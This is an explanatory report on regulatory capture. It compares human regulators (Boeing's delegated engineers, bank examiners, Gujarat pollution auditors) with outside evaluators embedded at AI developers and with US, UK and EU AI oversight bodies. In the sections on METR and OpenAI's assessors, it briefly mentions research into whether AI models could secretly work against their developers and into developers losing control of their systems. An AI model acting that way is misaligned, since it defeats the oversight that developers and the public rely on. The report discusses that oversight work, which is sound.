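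In 2015, Senator Tammy Baldwin and Representative Elijah Cummings proposed that financial regulators recuse themselves for two years from actions that would substantially benefit former employers or clients. The bill stalled in committee. Research by Kubic, Toynbee and Silva on SEC accountants suggests that two years may be too short, because the accountants' leniency faded only over several years. The accountants' ties were also indirect, and Toynbee notes that existing restrictions mostly cover direct ones. The study is a good reason to try longer and broader recusal, but it did not test whether recusal works.

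Recusal disrupts an agency's work least when its recruits come from many firms. If an agency hired its accountants in equal numbers from four large firms, it could exclude those who had worked for a company's auditor and still have three-quarters of them available. If most had come from one firm, the agency might have too few people left to review that firm's clients.

### Pay

Higher public pay narrows the gap between government and industry salaries, so officials have less reason to do what would win them an industry job. This should reduce leniency if firms hire officials who did them favours, but it may weaken the incentive to build a strong record if firms hire for skill. Higher pay could also help the regulator keep skilled people for longer.

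The OECD's survey suggests that pay affects hiring. Of the regulators that had to follow government pay scales, 61% said they paid less than the industry, compared with 37% of other regulators. Those bound by government pay scales were also more likely to report that pay made it hard to find skilled staff, but their staff turnover was not significantly different. The regulators reported this information themselves, and the survey did not measure whether better-paid staff made decisions less favourable to industry.

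How a regulator pays its staff may also matter. Jason Chen, Jakub Hajda and Joseph Kalmenovitz found that performance pay made regulators work harder but also led more of them, especially the productive ones, to leave for the private sector, according to ProMarket's page on Kalmenovitz.

De Chiara and Schwarz consider a bonus for officials who report evidence against a firm. In the earlier example, the firm could promise 1.8 for silence and the official wanted at least 1, so a bonus slightly above the difference of 0.8 would make honesty the better choice. If the firm dealt with the agency more often, it could credibly promise more. The bonus would then have to rise, and a conditional ban may be cheaper.

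### Rotation

Rotating inspectors should weaken both favours that depend on repeated dealings and sympathy that grows through daily contact. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends on the situation, which also suggests that moving inspectors could help.

The US patent office offers an indirect test of rotation. It assigns applications more or less at random, so no examiner works permanently with one law firm, yet examiners still favoured their future employers. Rotation does little to reduce the influence of job prospects if an official deals with each possible employer at some point and the firm can see who made the decision. But patent examiners do not spend months inside a law firm's offices, so this evidence says little about whether rotation prevents friendships or a shared outlook.

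Frequent rotation also wastes knowledge. If an inspector needs a year to understand a complex company, moving every three years means spending a third of the time learning, while moving every six means spending a sixth. Where a regulator oversees only a few firms, inspectors will soon return to one they already know. Replacing half a team at a time would preserve some knowledge of the company, and the newcomers could question things their colleagues had come to accept.

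## What happens when a regulator borrows expertise from the firms it oversees?

Borrowed experts tend to report honestly when the firm cannot choose them, control their pay or keep their findings from the regulator, and when someone re-checks their work. The best evidence for this is a randomised experiment with pollution auditors in India. Cooling-off periods and higher public pay do little to keep borrowed experts honest, because they already depend on the firm for a salary, a contract or access while they do the regulator's work.

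| Arrangement | Who picks the expert | Who pays | Who sees the findings | Who can suppress them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks delegated to the firm's employees | Usually the firm | The firm | The firm first, then the regulator | The firm's managers, or the employee by staying silent |
| Examiners resident at the firm | The regulator | The regulator, often from fees on firms | The regulator and usually the firm, rarely the public | The examiner's superiors |
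| Outside auditors hired by the firm | The firm | The firm | The firm first, then the regulator | The auditor, to keep the client |
| Secondment from the firm to the regulator | Both together | Either, by agreement | The regulator | The secondee, by leaving something out |

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' engineers approve parts of a design on its behalf, because it cannot employ enough specialists to check everything. Until 2009, it appointed Boeing's representatives individually and dealt with them directly. After that, Boeing chose the members of its own certification unit, who reported to Boeing managers. The unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff.

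Two of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a false reading from a single sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the stabilizer on the tail at a time, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Meanwhile, the FAA was delegating more of the checking to Boeing. According to the US transportation department's inspector general, it had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans early in the project and 79 of 91 by November 2016.

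The strongest evidence against delegation comes from the final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020). In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no sign that anyone had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who replied felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

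Other failures had little to do with delegation:

- Boeing designed MCAS to rely on one sensor and assumed that pilots would quickly recognise a malfunction.
- The FAA had kept the decision on pilot training for itself. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible.
- The FAA's flight-test staff knew that Boeing had strengthened MCAS, but key certification engineers at the same agency told the inspector general that they did not.
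- After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the aircraft could have as many as 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime without a fix, and let it keep flying.

Delegation therefore probably removed one chance to catch the fault, but it did not create the fault, and the FAA missed other chances that were entirely its own. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, thought FAA engineers would probably have examined MCAS more closely if they had fully understood it. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in 2020 that the delegation system was sound. Both views can be right if delegation works for routine checks but fails when an employee has to report something that would cost the employer a great deal.

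Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each new member of a manufacturer's certification unit and forbids the manufacturer's managers from interfering with the members' work. Boeing still pays the members of its own unit, however, and an expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had made retaliation against them harder but still possible.

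### Examiners at the bank and secondees at the ministry

Large US banks have examiners from their regulators working in their offices all year. The regulators choose and pay these examiners, who should therefore be much freer than Boeing's engineers to report bad news. In 2009, the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. Beim interviewed staff and reported that a number believed supervisors had shown "excessive deference to banks" and, as a result, had looked less hard for problems and had not pressed banks to fix them. One employee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

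Three weeks is too short for the hope of a job offer to explain much. Dependence on the bank's information is a better explanation, because an examiner who needs documents from the same managers every day has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Cultural capture may also have begun in that time. Beim also found problems inside the New York Federal Reserve, which staff described as a cautious organisation that valued consensus and where people hesitated to contradict their superiors. Even an examiner who is willing to confront a bank may find that nobody at head office wants to listen.

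Beim's report is weaker evidence about resident examiners than its best-known quotation suggests. He spoke to people looking back on a disaster, and he had no comparison group of examiners who visited banks only occasionally. Those examiners might have been less deferential but also less well informed. Rotating examiners could limit deference but leave them knowing less about the bank.

A regulator can borrow experts from a firm on secondment. The expert works under the regulator's instructions for a fixed period, but knows that a job at the firm is waiting. In 2013, the UK House of Commons Public Accounts Committee criticised the four largest accounting firms for lending staff to the Treasury to advise on new tax laws, then advising clients on how to use those laws to pay less tax. The committee singled out KPMG, whose staff had advised on tax relief for patents and whose marketing material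 then offered clients help with it.

The Treasury needed people who understood how companies would respond to the law, which might have had more loopholes without them. The case does not show that the secondees wrote it badly. But the firm gained an advantage even if its employees gave honest advice, because they returned knowing how the law worked and why.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high potential to pollute must have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

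They randomly divided 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat into two groups. The 240 factories in the control group went on choosing and paying their auditors. For the other 233, several things changed at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of factories and measured the same chimneys and drains again.
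- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers' readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, when about 59% did. Their readings clustered just below the legal limit, as one would expect if someone had chosen numbers that would pass and still look plausible. Across all pollutants, auditors in the control group wrongly reported that a factory was within the limit in 29% of readings.

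The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%, from 29 to about 6 in every 100 readings. Auditors who worked in both groups in the same period reported more truthfully at the factories in the new system, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Factories in the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on a measure that combined air and water pollutants, about the distance from the 50th to the 42nd percentile on a bell curve. The reductions came mostly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear because the regulator saved severe penalties, such as closure, for extreme violations. Auditors reported somewhat higher pollution even as real pollution fell, so a researcher with only the audit reports would have thought the reform had failed.

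### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment cannot tell us, because random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the re-checks all arrived together. A simple model illustrates why each might have achieved little alone. An auditor who cares only about money files a false report when

rL + e > pD.

- L is the future profit from keeping the client.
- r is how much an honest report of a violation raises the chance of losing that client.
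- e is the cost the auditor saves by inventing a reading instead of taking one.
- p is the chance that someone discovers a false report.
- D is what the auditor loses if that happens.

Suppose L is 100, r is 0.5, e is 20, p is 0.01 and D is 200. A false report gains the auditor 50 + 20 = 70, against an expected loss of 2. Random assignment reduces r to zero because the client no longer decides whom to hire, but the auditor still gains 20 by not measuring anything, against the same expected loss of 2. If the regulator keeps the old system and adds re-checks that raise p to 0.2, the expected loss rises to 40, but the auditor gains 70 and so still gains more than it expects to lose. With both changes, the gain is 20 and the expected loss is 40, so the auditor reports honestly.

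With other numbers, one change would be enough to make honesty the better choice. If D were 400, for example, re-checks alone would be enough. A government that copied only the central payment therefore could not count on getting the Gujarat results.

The bonus for accuracy began a year after the other changes, so researchers can compare the two years. The comparison only hints at the bonus's effect, because auditors may also have learned by then that the re-checks were real. The effect of better audits is easier to separate from the effect of more inspections. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four economists, reports on an experiment that doubled how often the Gujarat regulator inspected factories. Compliance rose only slightly, probably because the extra inspections were random and found fewer extreme polluters than inspections of factories the inspectors chose themselves.

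In 2015, Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors for the whole state.

### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the frontier developer Anthropic, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". As a precedent, he cited bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). On 15 October, the company announced that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, and that it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and share their conclusions.

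Access of this kind solves a problem with earlier evaluations, in which evaluators mostly tested the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a model may do serious harm while the company is still using it internally, and that much of the risk depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine by testing the model alone.

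Six METR employees have company equipment and workspace at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Under the terms described in Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

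METR's first large assessment from inside Anthropic had broader terms, perhaps because it began two months before the announcement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff at the company between 12 August and 29 October, who conducted about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

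Redactions had mattered much less before. In a March 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) counted five redactions and judged that publishing the passages would have done the company some harm without telling the public much more about the risk. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered four developers and had no important redactions beyond those it noted. The subject probably explains the difference. Competitors would like to know how a company speeds up its own research, so the company has the most reason to hide the evidence that matters most to the public.

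A committee of the UK House of Commons then asked Anthropic for the full report. On 4 December, White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title. He pointed out that a reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

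### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, the frontier developer OpenAI named four outside assessors, each with a defined task, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results, and can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.

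OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall well short of that promise, since OpenAI gives them only "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions six people for four months, or about 100 person-weeks if all are full-time, compared with fewer than 30 for METR's first stay at Anthropic. But more staff cannot make up for evidence they are not allowed to see. Apollo says that OpenAI narrowed the pilot, which could leave Apollo unable to reach a finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

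Apollo's publication terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, protect its conclusions better than its evidence. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but it may not ask for them merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so.

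That last rule could matter a great deal, because it gives the company most control over the kind of evidence that is hardest to obtain from outside. Boeing employees knew about the test pilot's slow reaction long before the regulator did. An embedded assessor who heard of something similar over lunch would have to find a record of it or hope that the company confirmed it. There are still fair reasons for the rule, since an employee may be mistaken, or may speak less freely if every remark could appear in print.

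### How the AI arrangements compare with Gujarat's

| Feature | Gujarat reform | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of checker | Random | Anthropic's | OpenAI's |
| Access | Direct measurement of emissions | Offices, equipment and internal tools | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use |
| Redaction | None before the regulator saw the results | Any non-public information in the first assessment, narrow categories under the October terms | Confidential information |
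| Publication | Reports to the regulator | METR publishes, with no company veto | Two public reports, with limits on employees' statements |
| Re-checks by others | A random sample | None announced | None announced |

METR's payment arrangements come closest to those of the Gujarat reform. It takes no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, and is funded mainly by donations. It refuses donations from employees of frontier developers but accepts large amounts of free use of those companies' models.

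Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture looks more like Gujarat's old system, because Anthropic chose Accenture to test its models and safeguards and pays it directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Accenture also runs the largest deployment of Anthropic's coding tool and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. An Accenture evaluator who reported bad results would therefore risk much more than one contract. Anthropic said that the money should come from a pool or from government, but that neither source exists yet.

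Financial independence is also weak evidence of impartiality when a company might buy its assessor. According to a report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. The refusal is reassuring, but a possible sale can tempt an assessor's owners just as a possible job tempts an official. OpenAI's protocols do include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

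Even an evaluator that takes no money from a company can depend on it. In the model of the Gujarat auditor, L was the profit from keeping a client. For METR, L is the value of continued access, which it needs for its work. Gyges points out that Anthropic can withdraw this access at will. A bank, by contrast, cannot turn away its examiners. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Such ties are one route to cultural capture. Random assignment would reduce the dependence on access, but it needs a supply of qualified evaluators, and it would not help much with social ties if most evaluators know the same people.

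METR's published work so far does not look deferential. Anthropic judged that its models had not reached a level meant to serve as an early warning, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that they had. METR agreed, however, that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. A harsher finding that might delay a valuable product would be a much better test of whether METR can contradict the company and keep its access.

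The largest gap is the lack of re-checks. An engineer can repeat a chimney reading the next day, but METR's estimate rests on interviews, internal data and judgement, so a second team might reasonably reach a different answer. That makes re-checks harder to arrange but also more useful, because a single evaluator's honest mistake would otherwise go unnoticed. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, has stressed that repeatable tests matter alongside access. Some of the four assessors at OpenAI could examine the same question separately, but their present tasks mostly differ.

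Truthful reports also reduced pollution in Gujarat because they reached a regulator that could close factories. METR and Apollo can warn the public, and a developer that cares about its reputation may respond, but neither organization can order a developer to change anything.

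## How independent and how well staffed are today's AI oversight bodies?

Most of today's AI oversight bodies are units inside government departments, so politicians can easily replace their heads or change their tasks. The EU has the strongest legal powers over frontier developers, and the UK's AI Security Institute probably has the strongest technical team. The US centre has no power to compel developers, no permanent head and a budget of $10 million. The centre's recent history is good evidence of political pressure but weak evidence of industry capture.

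In the US, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. In the EU, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, while national authorities supervise most products that use AI. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, places an office for frontier developers in the state's Department of Financial Services.

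| | US centre (CAISSI) | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office | National authorities in the EU | New York office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Commerce Department decisions | Government decision | Commission decision and AI Act | AI Act and national law | RAISE Act |
| Who can dismiss the head | Commerce Department, in practice with the White House | Its department, under civil service rules | The Commission, which can also move the head to another post | Varies by country | Presumably the superintendent of financial services, a governor's appointee |
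| Yearly budget | $10 million | About $80 million | Part of the Commission's budget | Varies by country | Fees from large frontier developers |
| Technical staff | Six small teams | More than 100 | Part of a staff of more than 125 | Varies by country | New office, no record yet |
| Legal powers | None over developers | None over developers | Demand documents, test models, restrict or recall them, fines of up to 3% of turnover | Inspect AI systems, order their withdrawal, fines of up to 7% of turnover | Make rules and collect safety reports; the attorney general can seek fines of up to $3 million |
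| Conflict-of-interest rules | One-year recusal from a former employer's matters; one-year contact ban for senior leavers | Some leavers need approval for new jobs for up to two years | Commission can block or limit new jobs for two years; one-year lobbying ban for senior leavers | Duty of impartiality, with details left to each country | Two-year ban on work for others on matters before the old agency |

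### Little protection on paper

The US and UK bodies would score zero on Gilardi's index because they are parts of ministries, and New York's office would probably score little higher. The EU AI Office is harder to classify. EU treaties require commissioners to be independent of national governments, but the office is part of the Commission's civil service. The AI Act gives the Commission the power to fine developers, so the office's staff can investigate a company, but politicians decide whether to fine it.

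In practice, independence therefore depends on how each government behaves, as it does for Germany's bank supervisor. In February 2025, the UK's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, neither of which required a vote in Parliament. At the same time, his department signed an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. A department that wants a developer's cooperation has some reason to avoid embarrassing that developer, although there is no public sign that the institute has softened a finding.

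The UK institute is unusually able to hire technical experts. It has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000, far above ordinary civil service pay, and its senior staff have included Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their expertise makes the institute less dependent on developers' explanations, but it still needs developers' consent to test a model before release. Hiring from industry also creates a risk that staff will share the outlook of their former employers.

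New York will instead fund its office through compulsory fees on large frontier developers, so the office will depend on a handful of companies for its income. This dependence is less risky than it was at the Office of Thrift Supervision, because savings institutions could choose another regulator, while a developer can hardly avoid New York. But if one company paid 40% of the fees, its financial troubles would quickly threaten the office's budget.

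New York's rule for departing staff is stricter than the federal one. For two years, former state employees may not appear before their old agency or accept pay for helping anyone with a matter before it, even if they only give advice behind the scenes. The rule dates from the 1987 reform that reportedly led several lawyers to leave state government.

### Three heads in four months

The Biden administration set up the US centre in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The Trump administration gave it its present name in 2026.

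In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead it. Burns was "reportedly pushed out after just four days", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign once the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The company was then in a legal battle with the administration, after refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

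Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gives a milder account. Her sources said that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department picked someone else, and an official thanked him for his willingness to serve. The accounts differ on whether he had started, but in both the department changed its mind within days. His online profile listed Anthropic as his employer, so if the Post is right that the White House was surprised, the department seems not to have consulted the White House properly.

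An ordinary conflict of interest would not have required his removal. Federal ethics rules generally bar new officials for a year from specific matters involving a former employer, unless their agency authorises them to take part. Recusal would have been awkward for the director of a centre that tests only a few companies' models, but a deputy could have handled Anthropic's models.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation. Fall resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that Fall's appointment had always been temporary. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but had not done so by early November.

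### Ten million dollars

The US centre's budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of the UK institute's, according to the Associated Press report published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If an employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, that budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing power. The US government spends more than this on testing AI, because the National Security Agency and other agencies also do such work, but the centre's small budget limits what it can do by itself.

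*NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) reported that CAISI was looking for AI experts in March. By the end of September, none of the six teams listed in NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* was hiring. These teams cover the security of AI agents, cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, general assessment of frontier models, AI use in real workplaces, and partnerships. The centre employs only US citizens, which rules out many AI researchers who work in the United States.

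### Closer to the White House

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

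The Associated Press (AP) reported a similar arrangement on 8 November. Two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, told the AP that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. Formally, the centre still reports to NIST's director.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. Both could happen, because a centre that needs other agencies' help might achieve more with White House backing but find it harder to publish a result that contradicts the president. An informal arrangement makes White House influence difficult for outsiders to detect, because it requires no change to a law or an organisation chart.

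### Which reports stopped

In June 2026, administration officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The story described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

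The order directed the Treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. It also let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. In a letter, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Kratsios and Cairncross to let the centre publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's role but argued that publishing findings helps American researchers and warns businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

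The Associated Press's statement in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. On 17 July, the centre released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which judged this Chinese model to be probably the most capable with freely downloadable weights when it came out. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about another Chinese model, followed six days later. The centre has also continued to issue voluntary guidance. On 24 November, it asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on measuring how much AI improves what people can do.

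The public was already learning little from the centre about individual American models. In NIST's news listing, all the assessments of single models since Trump returned to office concern Chinese ones, and American models appear mainly for comparison. In the Kimi K3 assessment, for example, the testers asked models to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, and the most capable American models completed 28.5. The centre evidently has detailed results for American models, which it tested with their safeguards switched off, but customers and legislators cannot tell from an average which company's model poses the greatest risk.

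Some of this secrecy has reasonable grounds. A detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help attackers, and companies that submit models voluntarily might stop if they expected bad publicity. But neither reason requires the centre to withhold every conclusion. It could publish an overall judgement and keep the method classified.

### Political pressure without proof of capture

The events of 2026 show how easily politicians can change an oversight body that has no legal protection. Without Congress passing a law, officials removed one director, left the post without a permanent replacement, reportedly restricted publication and drew senior staff towards the White House. A statute would make some of these changes harder, although after *Trump v. Slaughter* it might not protect the director from dismissal.

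The halt to reports might count as a shift towards the industry's interest under Carpenter and Moss's test, because the public lost information and developers were spared possible embarrassment. But capture also requires that the industry caused the shift, and there is no public evidence that a developer asked for the halt. A dispute between agencies and concern about national security explain it at least as well as industry pressure does.

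Burns's removal is even harder to read as a favour to the industry. The centre lost a director with industry expertise because, according to the Post, he had worked for a company the administration was fighting. His removal could point to the opposite danger, that an administration able to choose the centre's leaders according to which company it dislikes might also press for harsher treatment of that company and gentler treatment of its rivals.

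OpenAI had meanwhile asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. That is evidence against the idea that developers wanted to weaken it, but it doesn't prove that they want strict oversight. A well-funded centre that tests models only when developers agree may suit them much better than a regulator that can block a release.

The centre's official mission also makes leniency hard to interpret. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is industry's main contact point in government, evaluates risks to national security and guards against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This last task could put the centre at odds with the EU AI Office. A March presentation by NIST (2026) listed secure deployment among the centre's focus areas, along with support for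 the adoption of American AI at home and abroad.

The centre's position resembles that of the Minerals Management Service, which had to promote offshore drilling while keeping it safe. If the centre plays down a risk to help American companies sell abroad, it may be following instructions from elected politicians. That could harm the public as much as capture would, but a cooling-off period or a ban on hiring from industry would not fix the problem. Politicians would have to separate the two jobs or decide which comes first.

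Companies may still exert influence through political pressure. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's openness to outside interests and its cuts to agencies undermine trust in its oversight of AI. Stronger evidence of capture would be a record of a developer asking officials to suppress a report, or a pattern of the centre withholding bad results about companies with good access to the White House while releasing those about others.

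### What the EU requires of national authorities

Article 70 of the AI Act requires each of the 27 member states to have at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority. A notifying authority approves and monitors the organisations that certify high-risk AI systems. A market surveillance authority checks systems already on sale or in use, and can order a company to correct or withdraw them. One of the market surveillance authorities must act as the country's single point of contact.

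These authorities must use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". They need adequate money and equipment, and enough permanent staff who understand AI, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and safety in depth. Governments must review these needs every year and report to the Commission every two years on whether the authorities have enough money and people.

Article 70 does not prescribe a term of office, a rule on dismissal or a cooling-off period. A government can therefore give the work to an agency whose head a minister can dismiss at will, as long as the agency acts impartially. Article 70 alone would leave most of Gilardi's 21 questions unanswered.

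The Act sets stricter independence rules for the supervisors of certain high-risk uses of AI, including those in policing, border control and the courts. Article 74 assigns these uses to data protection authorities or to other authorities that meet the same conditions. The EU directive that sets those conditions requires the authorities' members to be free from outside influence, and allows a government to dismiss them only for serious misconduct or because they no longer qualify for the job. The stronger protection applies where the government itself is likely to be the user. This makes sense as a defence against politicians, but it was not designed to prevent a private developer from capturing its supervisor.

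Governments had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and many missed the deadline. Those that acted chose very different arrangements:

- Denmark met the deadline and gave the main role to its Agency for Digital Government, which belongs to a ministry.
- Spain had already created a new AI supervision agency, attached to the ministry responsible for digital policy.
- Italy chose its existing agencies for digital government and cybersecurity in a law of September 2025. Both answer to the government.
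- Ireland had named 15 existing authorities by September 2025.
- Germany's cabinet approved a bill only in February 2026. It gave the main role to the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy, with an independent chamber for the sensitive uses.

Existing regulators know their industries and may already have legal protection for their independence, so it is often sensible to give them responsibility for AI oversight. But this can spread scarce expertise thinly. If a country could hire 30 AI specialists and divided them equally among 15 authorities, each would have two, and one resignation would halve an authority's AI expertise. A shared team could serve all 15, but the authorities might then depend on its judgement as they might otherwise depend on a company's.

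National authorities mostly oversee the many companies that sell or use AI systems, such as a bank that scores loan applicants. The risk of capture is probably greater at the AI Office, which oversees a much smaller group of model developers.

### The EU's scientific panel

The Act gives the AI Office outside expertise through a scientific panel, whose members the Commission selects. Rules adopted in March 2025 allow up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. They can send the office a formal warning, or "qualified alert", if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can also appoint experts from the panel to evaluate a model on its behalf.

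Article 68 requires panel members to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and forbids them to seek or take instructions from anyone. Each member must publicly declare their interests, and the AI Office must have procedures to prevent and manage conflicts of interest. The independence requirement goes further than recusal, because it should keep employees of frontier developers off the panel.

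Publishing the declarations lets journalists and rival companies check them, but this works less well for ties that members do not see as conflicts. An academic might have no contract with a developer but rely on its free computing power, have former students who work there or hope to work there later. The article does not say whether a research grant from a developer ends a member's independence. A very strict reading could exclude many of the people who know the most about frontier models, while a loose one would make the requirement mean little.

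### Where officials go afterwards

Hardly any systematic data exists on the careers of AI officials. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* studied 27 former chief AI officers of US federal agencies and found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers instead of redirecting them. This gives little support to the idea that the post routinely turns career public servants into industry employees.

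But it is limited evidence about capture. Chief AI officers mainly manage how their own agencies use AI, so most have no power over frontier developers. Someone who came from a technology company and returned to one would also be continuing an existing career, even though that is a clear example of the revolving door.

*Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026) lists moves between the Biden administration and the AI industry. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, first published the list in August 2026 and updated it in September. The list can help reporters find cases worth investigating, but it cannot show how common such moves are because it leaves out officials who went elsewhere. It also covers only the Biden administration, so it cannot be used for a comparison with Trump's.

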